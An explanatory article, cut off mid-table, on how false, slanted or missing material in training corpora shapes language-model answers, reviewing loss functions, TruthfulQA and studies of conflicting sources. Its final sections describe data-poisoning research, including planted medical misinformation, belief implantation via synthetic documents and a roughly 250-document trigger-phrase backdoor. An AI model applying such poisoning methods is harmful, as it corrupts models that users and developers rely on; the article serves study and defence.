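# How Errors and Biases in Training Data Reach Language Models

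## What does a language model take from its training text?

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These models learn most of what they can say about the world from a training corpus, the collection of text that developers train them on, rather than from facts entered by hand. A corpus of trillions of words contains superstitions, outdated statistics, propaganda and jokes as well as sound information. Whether that material appears in a model's answers depends first on what training optimises.

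### Next-token prediction

Models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. "DEEPSEEK", for instance, may be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1 and large if it was near 0. The software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the penalty for the same text slightly smaller.

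The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p} [ −log p̂(x) ]

Here p is the distribution of the training text, p̂ is the model's distribution, and E is the average over documents x drawn from p. A document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the formula adds up the penalties for each token.

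Take an invented example. A corpus contains the words "Cracking your knuckles causes" ten times. Seven times the next word is "arthritis", which is a myth, and three times it is "nothing". Using natural logarithms, three possible models would pay the following:

| Probability of "arthritis" | Probability of "nothing" | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
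| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The model that matches the corpus gets the best score, and the model that mostly gives the correct answer gets the worst, because the formula has no term for truth. If seven of the ten sentences had been right, the same arithmetic would have favoured the right answer, so a model learns true things only to the extent that its text is true. If the software then always picks the most likely token, an answer found in 70 percent of the sentences becomes the model's answer every time.

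In real corpora, unlike in this example, the wording around a claim differs from place to place, so a model can learn that "arthritis" comes next in folk advice and "nothing" in medical reviews. Which answer the model gives to a plain question is a separate issue.

### What the corpus contains, and the order of training

Most developers keep their corpora private. Even "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, need not come with their data, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the exceptions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list both the text they had available and the text they used for pretraining:

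| Kind of text | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

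The two token columns differ because developers set a mixture weight for each source, which determines its share of training regardless of its share of the available text. Training used the code about three times. It used only about a third of the available web documents, which quality filters and deduplication had already reduced from 252.6 billion crawled documents to 9.7 billion. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply roughly one token in 2,400.

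The row for web pages combines news sites, forums, shops and blogs. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, uses finer categories, with separate collections of US court decisions, government documents, books, online discussions, and patents going back to 1782. Proportions also vary widely between corpora. Legal and legislative documents make up 24 percent of the 20 billion tokens used to train *Manacá-1B* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, so its training text reflects the habits of legal drafting far more than a general web corpus does.

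Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Continual pretraining continues the same next-token prediction on new text. Olmo's developers used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a stage they call midtraining, and then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. Other groups continue training a finished model on specialized text, such as medical text. Nearly 6 percent of Olmo's midtraining text consists of synthetic question-and-answer items derived from Reddit, so a forum claim can enter training once as a post and again as a question-and-answer item.

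Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. Olmo 3's post-training consisted of imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure grades the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The objective can now include something other than the likelihood of existing text, but it includes truth only if the people who write the examples and scoring rules put it there.

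### False facts, slants and gaps

The knuckle myth is a false claim stated in the corpus, and someone can look it up and find it wrong. Errors of this kind are the easiest to test for because testers can compare the model's answer with the right one.

A language model can learn a slant from text that contains no false statements. For example, a newspaper archive might cover every strike in terms of the delays it caused and never in terms of the wages at issue. Even if each article is accurate, next-token training teaches the model to associate "strike" with "chaos" and "commuters", because those words tend to follow it in the archive. The association can later affect how the model summarises a labour dispute or which adjectives it chooses. Detecting the slant requires comparisons, for example between the model's wording for one group and its wording for another.

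A corpus can also have gaps, where it lacks one side of a matter. A model cannot correct these alone, because the loss is averaged over documents drawn from the corpus, so the model incurs no penalty for ignoring a document that was left out. Olmo 3's developers kept only English-language web pages, and their copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023. If one party to a border dispute publishes in English and the other does not, such a corpus contains the first party's case and little of the reply. This gap would remain even if every sentence in the corpus were accurate.

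### Errors that no text contained

A transmitted error is a false statement that a model makes because its training text made it. Models also produce invented errors, which no training text contained. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

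Their explanation starts from an easier task, sorting an even mix of valid and erroneous statements into the two groups. Any language model can serve as a sorter: accept a statement if the model's probability for it exceeds a fixed threshold. They prove that

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text does. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates, and next-token training pushes δ towards zero. What remains is the sorting error, which is large wherever the right answer follows no pattern and the corpus does not give it.

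The corpus can help estimate how often a model will invent facts. In a large sample, the share of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday facts in a corpus occur once, the corpus must have missed many other birthdays. A model that imitates the text faithfully will confidently state birthdays for those people too, with no means of knowing the dates. The expected rate of invented birthdays is therefore at least 20 percent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had reached this bound earlier, and added that pretraining gives no comparable statistical reason to invent facts that tend to occur more than once.

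The proofs assume a corpus without mistakes, so even perfect cleaning would leave invented errors in a base model. Kalai and colleagues treat transmitted errors as a separate cause that needs no proof, citing the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". A model could avoid inventing errors by saying "I don't know", and post-training could teach it to. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for that answer, so guessing is the better strategy for developers who want high scores.

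### TruthfulQA and the imitation of myths

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known attempt to measure transmitted errors, defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The paper contrasts this with a failure to learn, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643). No training corpus would make that wrong answer likely. A larger model fits its training text better, so it should get more arithmetic right and also repeat more myths.

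"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, from health and law to conspiracy theories. Of these, 437 remained from a larger set after questions that GPT-3 consistently got right were discarded. The other 380 were written afterwards without that check. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, while a person with web access, answering a sample of 250, reached 94 percent.

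Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17 percent less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

Questions selected to defeat GPT-3 might exploit quirks of phrasing rather than learned myths. Lin and colleagues checked this by changing one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same decline with size although nobody had filtered the questions against it. The most natural reading is that the models imitate myths in their training text, but this is inferred from their behaviour and not from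 a count of the myths in their corpora.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared successive model sizes in 14 families and found that TruthfulQA scores fall as general ability rises among small models, but rise with ability past a size that differs by family. Scores did not show this initial decline at any size tested in Phi and Gemma, two families trained on curated data. This suggests that the corpus is one cause, although those families also differ from the rest in other ways. TruthfulQA's creators similarly reported in a January 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, that base models now seem to improve with scale. They also found that base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, and attributed much of the difference to post-training.

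Current scores are hard to compare with the 58 percent of 2021 because the test exists in several formats. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators replaced that version with a choice between one true and one false answer, and judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on it. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) also picked the correct answers in the new version 68.9 percent of the time without the questions, using six surface features such as length and the number of negations. They released a cleaned set of 476 pairs. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating its corpus, particularly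 on less famous subjects.

### Beliefs, and pages read during a conversation

A single wrong answer shows little about what a model has absorbed. Here, a model's "belief" means a claim that it asserts or relies on consistently across differently worded questions and tasks. The term does not imply that the model has an inner life. Researchers measure beliefs by asking the model directly, giving it multiple-choice questions, setting tasks that depend on the claim, and challenging its answers.

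The answer a model writes can differ from the one it gives a higher probability. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compares the probabilities three models gave to true and false answers with what they then wrote. Each model had received 128 false statements for every target fact. On one set of questions about cities, a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, asserted the planted falsehood 17 times. In ten of those cases it had given the true answer a higher probability, so a test based only on the probabilities would have counted all ten as correct.

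A model's ability to recognise dubious text does not protect it in training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies facts implanted through artificial documents. A Llama model rated many of the documents as very probably machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs. This is what we would expect from the loss function, which penalises a model for failing to predict a document whether or not the document looks credible.

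When a chatbot uses retrieval, such as searching the web and quoting a page, the retrieved text is added to the conversation as input, and the model's weights do not change. An error on the page has an identifiable source, which the user can often open, and it stops affecting answers once the page is corrected or the conversation ends. An error learned in training, however, comes with no record of its source and can affect every conversation until someone retrains the model.

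*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models trained on 10,000 artificial documents about a single false fact with a model trained to adopt whatever facts its prompt stated. The belief supplied through the prompt gave way more easily when a user pushed back over several turns. Another weakness of retrieval is that the model has to choose which sources to trust. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer and larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at giving reliable sources more weight.

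Before attributing a wrong answer to a model's training text, a researcher has to rule out that it came from a web search. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, got three wrong titles, and recorded that none of the models had searched the web.

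## When sources contradict each other, which version does the model learn?

In the knuckle-cracking example, the model with the lowest loss repeated each version of the claim exactly as often as it appeared in the corpus. Real models don't match the corpus frequencies that closely. They have a limited number of weights and see most sentences only a few times, so they learn some patterns more readily than others. When sources contradict each other, this sometimes favours the correct version. The size of the effect depends on the kind of error, and perhaps on cues such as writing style and source.

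### Correct and wrong solutions to the same problem

Mathematics is convenient for studying contradictions because software can check every answer and list the possible mistakes. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) from scratch on problems in arithmetic, factorization, equation solving and differentiation. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and neither solution is labeled as correct or wrong.

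The corpora differ in the kind of error their wrong solutions contain. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. To produce random errors, the generator inserts a plausible slip at some step, which might give 2x + 11, and then an unrelated slip in the next problem. To produce coherent errors, it applies one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of a type. This problem then comes out as 2x + 5, and every other expansion is wrong in the same way.

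The first version of the paper, from March 2026, tested models by comparing the probability they gave the correct answer with the probability they gave one wrong answer. The correct answer got the higher probability 83.1 percent of the time against random errors and about half the time against coherent ones. The newest version still finds a difference between the two kinds of error, but shows that this comparison exaggerates it.

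Suppose a problem has four plausible wrong answers and the generator picks one at random. A model that has learned only the frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest four ways, 0.125 each. The correct answer beats any single wrong one by 0.5 to 0.125, so this model wins every pairwise comparison without leaning towards the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore switched to a measure that counts all the wrong answers the generator could have produced:

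share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

For the frequency-copying model, the correct answer's share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. Only a share above 0.5 means the correct answer gets more probability than its frequency explains. The correction is large in practice. One set of 3.5-million-parameter models picked the correct answer in 76.3 percent of pairs, but the correct answer's share on the same problems was 0.502.

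The table gives the share of the correct answer, in percent, for four model sizes. The last two columns come from a second corpus, in which each problem appears once, solved correctly or wrongly.

| Parameters | Random errors, each problem twice | Random errors, each problem once | Coherent errors, each problem once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
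| 26 million | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

On the main corpus, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct answer to random errors 59.0 percent of the time, and no smaller model showed a preference. On the second corpus, the preference began at 12 million parameters. When the errors in the main corpus were coherent, the models preferred the correct answer only 43.5 to 48.8 percent of the time. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to differences in answer length and concludes that the models had no preference either way.

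A model that has not learned the arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong answers, so the very low figures for small models do not mean that they favoured mistakes. Even after training on a corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1 percent on a version of this measure, while the largest gave it 99.7 percent. A slight preference for correct answers in the small models could easily go unnoticed.

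At 86 million parameters, the preference over random errors persists even when the correct answer is outnumbered. With four random wrong solutions for every correct one, copying frequencies would give a share of 20 percent, and the models reached 36.1. Frequency matters much more when the errors are coherent. Where 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models favoured its answer in 72 percent of comparisons, and where 80 percent did, in 90 percent. (Pairwise comparison is fair here, since each problem has only one wrong answer.)

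Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions. At the largest size, models trained on random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems, and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5 percent. Part of this gap arises because random errors spread probability across several wrong answers. If the correct answer has half the probability and four wrong answers divide the other half, a model that always writes its most likely answer will write the correct one. A chatbot trained on scattered mistakes can therefore answer correctly even when it has no preference for the truth.

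### Why some errors are easier to learn

The paper's title refers to a theory about the remaining nine points. The cross-entropy loss equals the length of the shortest code that the model's predictions allow for the text, so training a better predictor is the same as training a better compressor. One rule of algebra takes less space to write down than a thousand unrelated errors, each of which needs its own entry. According to the theory, the correct answer has an advantage because it belongs to the more compact system, and that advantage should grow step by step as the description of the false system gets longer.

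Krestnikov designed two experiments to show this gradual growth, but has since withdrawn the conclusion. In one, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, which the generator picked at random. Going from one rule to ten raised the pairwise score from 46.6 to 88.3 percent, but the share of the correct answer fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. The other used a false rule that drew on 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's score against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent, but its score against all possible wrong answers fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. In both experiments, the added complexity had mainly made it harder to guess which wrong answer would appear, which raised the pairwise score without making the model favor the correct answer more.

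A further experiment tests predictability directly. Every wrong product equals the right product plus an offset, and a ten-entry table supplies the offsets. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem decides which entry applies. If the entry for 3 is +5, for instance, then 23 × 4 always comes out as 97 instead of 92. Harder versions choose the entry from the sum of two or three digits. These are the results for models with 474 million parameters:

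| What decides the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | 54.9% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9% |
| One digit of the problem | 43.4% |
| Sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| Sum of three digits | 48.8% |

When the model can learn to predict the wrong answer from the problem, the correct answer loses its advantage, and the model gives it less often than its frequency in the training data would predict. For random errors, errors from one false rule and errors in one digit, the share of correct answers was nearly the same across models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

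The 43.4 percent share is low because the model also gave probability to wrong answers other than the one in the table. Of the probability given to the correct answer and the table's wrong answer, the correct one still took 65.1 percent. The model may have shifted towards the false system, or it may just have become less sure of the right one, and we cannot tell which from the saved results. The chance and one-digit corpora also contained different problems, so an experiment with the same problems in both would be more convincing.

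A consistent false rule is not always as easy to learn as the true one. With the false rule that used a single stored constant, the correct answer stayed above 50 percent at every size. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule make the difference.

All of these models are small next to commercial ones, and almost all the evidence comes from mathematics. One extension used Wikipedia paragraphs in which the generator replaced names, always using the same substitute for a given name. The models chose the original paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs, which suggests that they did not discount consistent substitutions in ordinary prose either. A parallel test with random substitutions is not a valid comparison, because the probability is split among thousands of possible names and the models would choose the original nearly every time anyway.

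### What is true and what sounds true

In real text, plausibility can take the place of a false rule. Most plausible statements are true, so plausibility is a good guide to a corpus except on surprising facts and popular misconceptions. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows truth or plausibility. They showed it examples where the two agree, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labeled as false. Then they asked about claims where the two differ. "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" is true but sounds false, while "Frogs are reptiles" is false but may sound true. The test has 287 surprising truths and 277 misconceptions.

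The researchers ran the test on checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, for Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and the Swiss model Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. The models switched back and forth between plausible and true answers, even late in training, rather than shifting gradually toward the true ones. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. Such switches can be abrupt. In a related test, the correct answers to the example sums happen to run 1, 2, 3, so a model can either do the next sum or continue the count. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model did the sums correctly 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, when it continued the count instead, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

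Random noise in training does not explain these swings well, since one additional training step barely changed the probabilities and averaging neighbouring checkpoints only reduced the swings. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general patterns compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data influences which prevail. They tested this idea only on a small scale.

The result concerns base models, and the examples in the prompt were chosen to push them towards the shallow reading. It is still evidence against the idea that scale alone solves the problem. Across the whole set of tests, models with more parameters followed the general pattern more often, but a model trained on trillions of tokens could still judge claims by how they sounded.

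### Frequency, style and the reputation of a source

When two accounts conflict, a reader may consider how many people support each one, how carefully each is written, and who wrote it. Text contains signs of all three, and these signs may affect how much weight a model gives each claim.

The factor with the strongest evidence is how often each version appears in the training data. Besides the coherent-error results above, Krestnikov cites a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, which found that models answer a question more accurately when more documents in the corpus support the answer. When the model sees each version may matter too. *LMEnt* (2025) checked a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that it learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining, with the largest share of new facts learned in the final interval. Counting how often each version appears in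 the whole corpus is therefore an imperfect way to predict which one the model will retain.

To isolate the effect of style, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. Five texts in newspaper style might place a person's birth in one city, and five in the style of a novel might place it in another. The researchers then trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the texts and counted how often it gave the newspaper version the higher probability. If style made no difference, it would do so about 50 percent of the time.

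| Version compared | Preferred over | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Correct spelling | Misspelled text | 59.5% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |

The model still preferred newspapers when the questions were written in the style of a novel, so it was not simply matching the style of the question. The strength of this preference varied widely by type of fact. The model chose the newspaper version over the novel version for 80.1 percent of birth dates but only 55.0 percent of employers. Larger models in the Pythia family had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

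Li and colleagues think the model prefers newspapers to novels because formal texts tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested this by adding neutral texts that agreed with one or the other. The preference disappeared when the neutral texts agreed with each equally often, and it reversed when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten. So a model can learn to favour any style that usually agrees with its other training text. The researchers ran these experiments by further training an existing model on artificial biographies, and nobody has repeated them in full pretraining.

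A source's track record can have a similar effect. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions, roughly "xyz is Cleopatra", with one of two meaningless tags in front of each. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and definitions with the other never did. They then trained the model on new definitions alone. It learned more from those with the reliable tag, although nothing in the new text showed which were right.

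The same tendency makes a reliable source's mistakes more damaging. In a variant of the experiment where the tags were usually, rather than always, right or wrong, the model absorbed false definitions from the mostly reliable source more than true ones from the mostly unreliable source. The effect was generally small, but it became noticeable at one billion parameters and also appeared in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, and the effect weakened as they increased the number of examples per update. It may therefore not carry over to large-scale pretraining, where developers use very large batches.

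### Truthful and untruthful personas

Tags and styles are features of individual sources. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group sources more broadly. Writers who are accurate on one subject tend to be accurate on others and to share features such as a formal style, so a model can represent them as one truthful "persona". When a question resembles text from that group, the model answers as the group would.

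The experiments used Alpaca, a chatbot from 2023, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A simple classifier, given only Alpaca's internal activations on the question, could predict somewhat better than chance whether its answer would be truthful. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39.0 to 74.4 percent, and training it on false answers lowered that figure to 9.8 percent. Training on general question-and-answer data brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from practice with the format.

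The model might have learned a shortcut, because "no" is often the right reply in TruthfulQA. When human graders scored answers on a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent after training on true answers, well within the margin of error. The fall to 30.7 percent after training on false answers was much clearer. These results fit a persona account, but they are better evidence that a model can carry untruthfulness from one topic to another than that it can carry truthfulness.

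Joshi and colleagues built a small artificial corpus so that they could control the sources. It contained equations by imaginary authors who used correct or incorrect meanings of operators. When some authors were reliable on every operator and others on none, a model correctly extended a new author's record to an operator it had never seen that author use. When each author was reliable on only some operators, the model failed to do this and gave mostly wrong answers for the most reliable new author. This mechanism works only if the text contains groups of consistently truthful writers.

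Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why next-token training would reward such grouping. Imagine passages of two statements each. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first statement to work out which kind of passage it is reading can predict the second one better. If the number of possible answers is very large, the saving in loss is

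H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the passages are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. In real text the two statements are much less closely linked. In a collection of news articles labelled for whether each event had happened, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be if false labels were scattered independently, but still less than once in a thousand pairs.

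In this model, a "true" answer is only the one that usually follows a given subject in the corpus. If most documents repeat a myth, the same mechanism makes the myth count as a sign that a passage is reliable, and the correction as a sign that it is unreliable.

Evidence from larger models concerns how they treat conflicting sources in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters two conflicting descriptions of an invented person, place or product, each with an invented source. Eleven of the 13 favoured both government bodies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Models in that size range have evidently learned to rank sources at some stage of their training. The experiment does not test whether they also applied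 that ranking during training, by learning less from a forum post than from a ministry's website.

### Errors that institutions repeat

Suppose a health agency publishes a wrong conversion factor for a drug, and hospitals, textbooks and newspapers copy it for ten years. Meanwhile, thousands of forum users misremember the correct factor, each in a different way. A model trained on all this text would spread probability across the forum users' many wrong numbers, so none of them is likely to overtake the right one. The model is more likely to learn the agency's error, because it is a single number that appears often, in formal prose, and comes from a source that is right about most other things.

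Each of these features makes a false claim easier to learn in at least one of the experiments above, so a model should be more likely to learn a consistent institutional error than the same number of scattered mistakes. This is an inference, because none of these researchers put a real institutional error into a large model's pretraining corpus and compared the result with a matched control, a model trained in the same way on the same amount of text but with scattered errors. The cues may also overlap. Formality and reliability could both be proxies for agreement with the rest of the corpus, in which case adding their separate effects would count the same influence twice.

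In the mathematical experiments, a coherent error did no better than the truth when the two were equally frequent, and beat it only when the error was in the majority. A coherent error may also lose some of its advantage when it conflicts with other facts. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the result to the coherent problems, the smallest model chose the correct answer in 70.9 percent of pairs, although nobody has confirmed this with the share measure. A wrong conversion factor produces doses that disagree with other records, some of which may be in the corpus. But an institution's habitual way of describing a group of people, or its choice of which cases to write about, doesn't make any calculation fail, so this kind of check can't expose it.

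## How much false text does it take to change a model's answers?

Models trained on Krestnikov's algebra corpora favored a consistent false rule over the true one once the false rule had a clear majority, but those corpora contained only algebra. In a general corpus, false text on any one subject is a tiny part of the whole. The amount of false text is the dose, and experimenters measure it in ways that are hard to compare. Suppose 1,000 false articles about a drug, each 500 tokens long, enter a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. They make up about one token in 12 million, but if the corpus has only 200 other articles about the drug, they are also five-sixths of its articles on the subject.

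### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

Data poisoning means planting harmful text where developers will collect it for training. In the *Nature Medicine* article *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack by adding AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used public corpus. When the misinformation made up 0.001 percent of the training data, the risk of medically harmful output rose significantly, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 percent rise in harmful completions. These results measure how often a model produces harmful text, not whether it learned to treat any particular falsehood as true.

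The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, because a benchmark averages over many subjects and the false text concerned only a few. Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu found something similar in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using MMLU, an exam of 14,042 questions across many school and university subjects. A model they trained on false capital cities scored 4.39 points below its starting level. A matched control trained on true capitals lost almost as much, and the difference of 0.31 points was within the margin of error. The extra training had lowered the score, and whether the capitals were true or false made little difference to it.

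### Overwriting facts a model already knows

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, used much larger doses. They continued pretraining models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family. Their training text covered 52 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, such as cheetah or tiger for the fastest animal and 79 or 78 for the atomic number of gold. They wrote both versions in the style of news, forums, encyclopedias, social media and academic prose.

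The training text covered only these facts, so a "poisoning ratio" of 10 percent means that a tenth of the text about them was false, not a tenth of a general corpus. At that ratio, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent at a ratio of 50 percent, and to more than 55 percent at ratios of 90 percent or more. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, which overstates the effect at 50 percent.) At every ratio, about 30 percent of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. So after equal amounts of true and false text, roughly 40 percent of answers were still correct, perhaps because the models had learned the right answers in their original pretraining.

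Preferences held steady over long stretches of training and then flipped quickly. When the training text was entirely false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, but their settings allow 1,024 tokens per step, so the total could be as high as about a million.

They also looked for where in the network the answer changes. A transformer passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and the logit lens converts the numbers at any one layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model stopped there. In the three-billion-parameter model, the false answer overtook the true one mainly in the last dozen of 36 layers. On some questions this happened much earlier. The model switched from zebra to okapi by layer 9, for example, whereas it kept cheetah ahead of tiger until layer 26. At the final layer, the average odds favoured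 the false answer by about 1,500 to 1 after purely false text and by 4.5 to 1 after half-false text. The 4.5 to 1 average is hard to reconcile with a false-answer rate of around 30 percent, unless a minority of strongly flipped questions dominates the average.

When the researchers replaced a late layer's activations in the poisoned model with those of a clean model, up to 56.8 percent of the flipped preferences switched back. The swap may simply have supplied the clean model's answer, since activations that late in the network already carry most of it. The result therefore doesn't establish that the poisoned model still stores the right answer.

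These models also got worse in more general ways. When asked to justify a false answer, they gave coherent explanations early in training but repetitive fragments after 1,000 steps. Their scores on a commonsense test fell severely, much further than after training on unpoisoned text.

### Thousands of documents for one fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 artificial documents of about 500 tokens each, all about a single false fact. The model usually began to assert the fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

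The amount of false text needed depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with. With 10,000 documents, the model already gave false answers at high rates about plausible events, such as a golfer turning down a new league. More text continued to raise the rate for a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions predicted fairly well how far training would succeed, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

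For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set for the same number of training steps. But for one implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80 to 50 percent.

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite famous experts and institutions, invented ones, or none. The choice of sources made no clear difference, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the documents' effect on some tests. This suggests that a source's reputation does not have a strong effect, at least when all the documents agree. Krasheninnikov's models, by contrast, could learn during training which tags marked reliable text.

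### The 250-document result

The best-known figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although they made up a 43 times smaller share of the largest corpus than of the smallest.

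The documents installed a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular phrase in the prompt triggers. In the main experiment, the phrase made the model produce gibberish, and without it the model behaved normally. Such a phrase occurs almost nowhere else in the corpus, so little other text teaches the model to respond to it differently. By contrast, a false claim about a vaccine has to compete with thousands of accurate pages about that vaccine and much else the model has learned about immunity. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 articles can change a model's beliefs.

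The main results so far look like this next to each other, together with those from the capital-city experiment described below:

| Experiment | Models | False text | Dose | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alber and colleagues | Trained on a poisoned version of the Pile | Medical misinformation | 0.001% of training data | Harmful completions up 4.8%, benchmarks unchanged |
| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, continual pretraining | Short passages in five styles | 10%, 50%, and 90 to 100% of the text about each fact | False answers 5–9%, 27–33%, over 55% |
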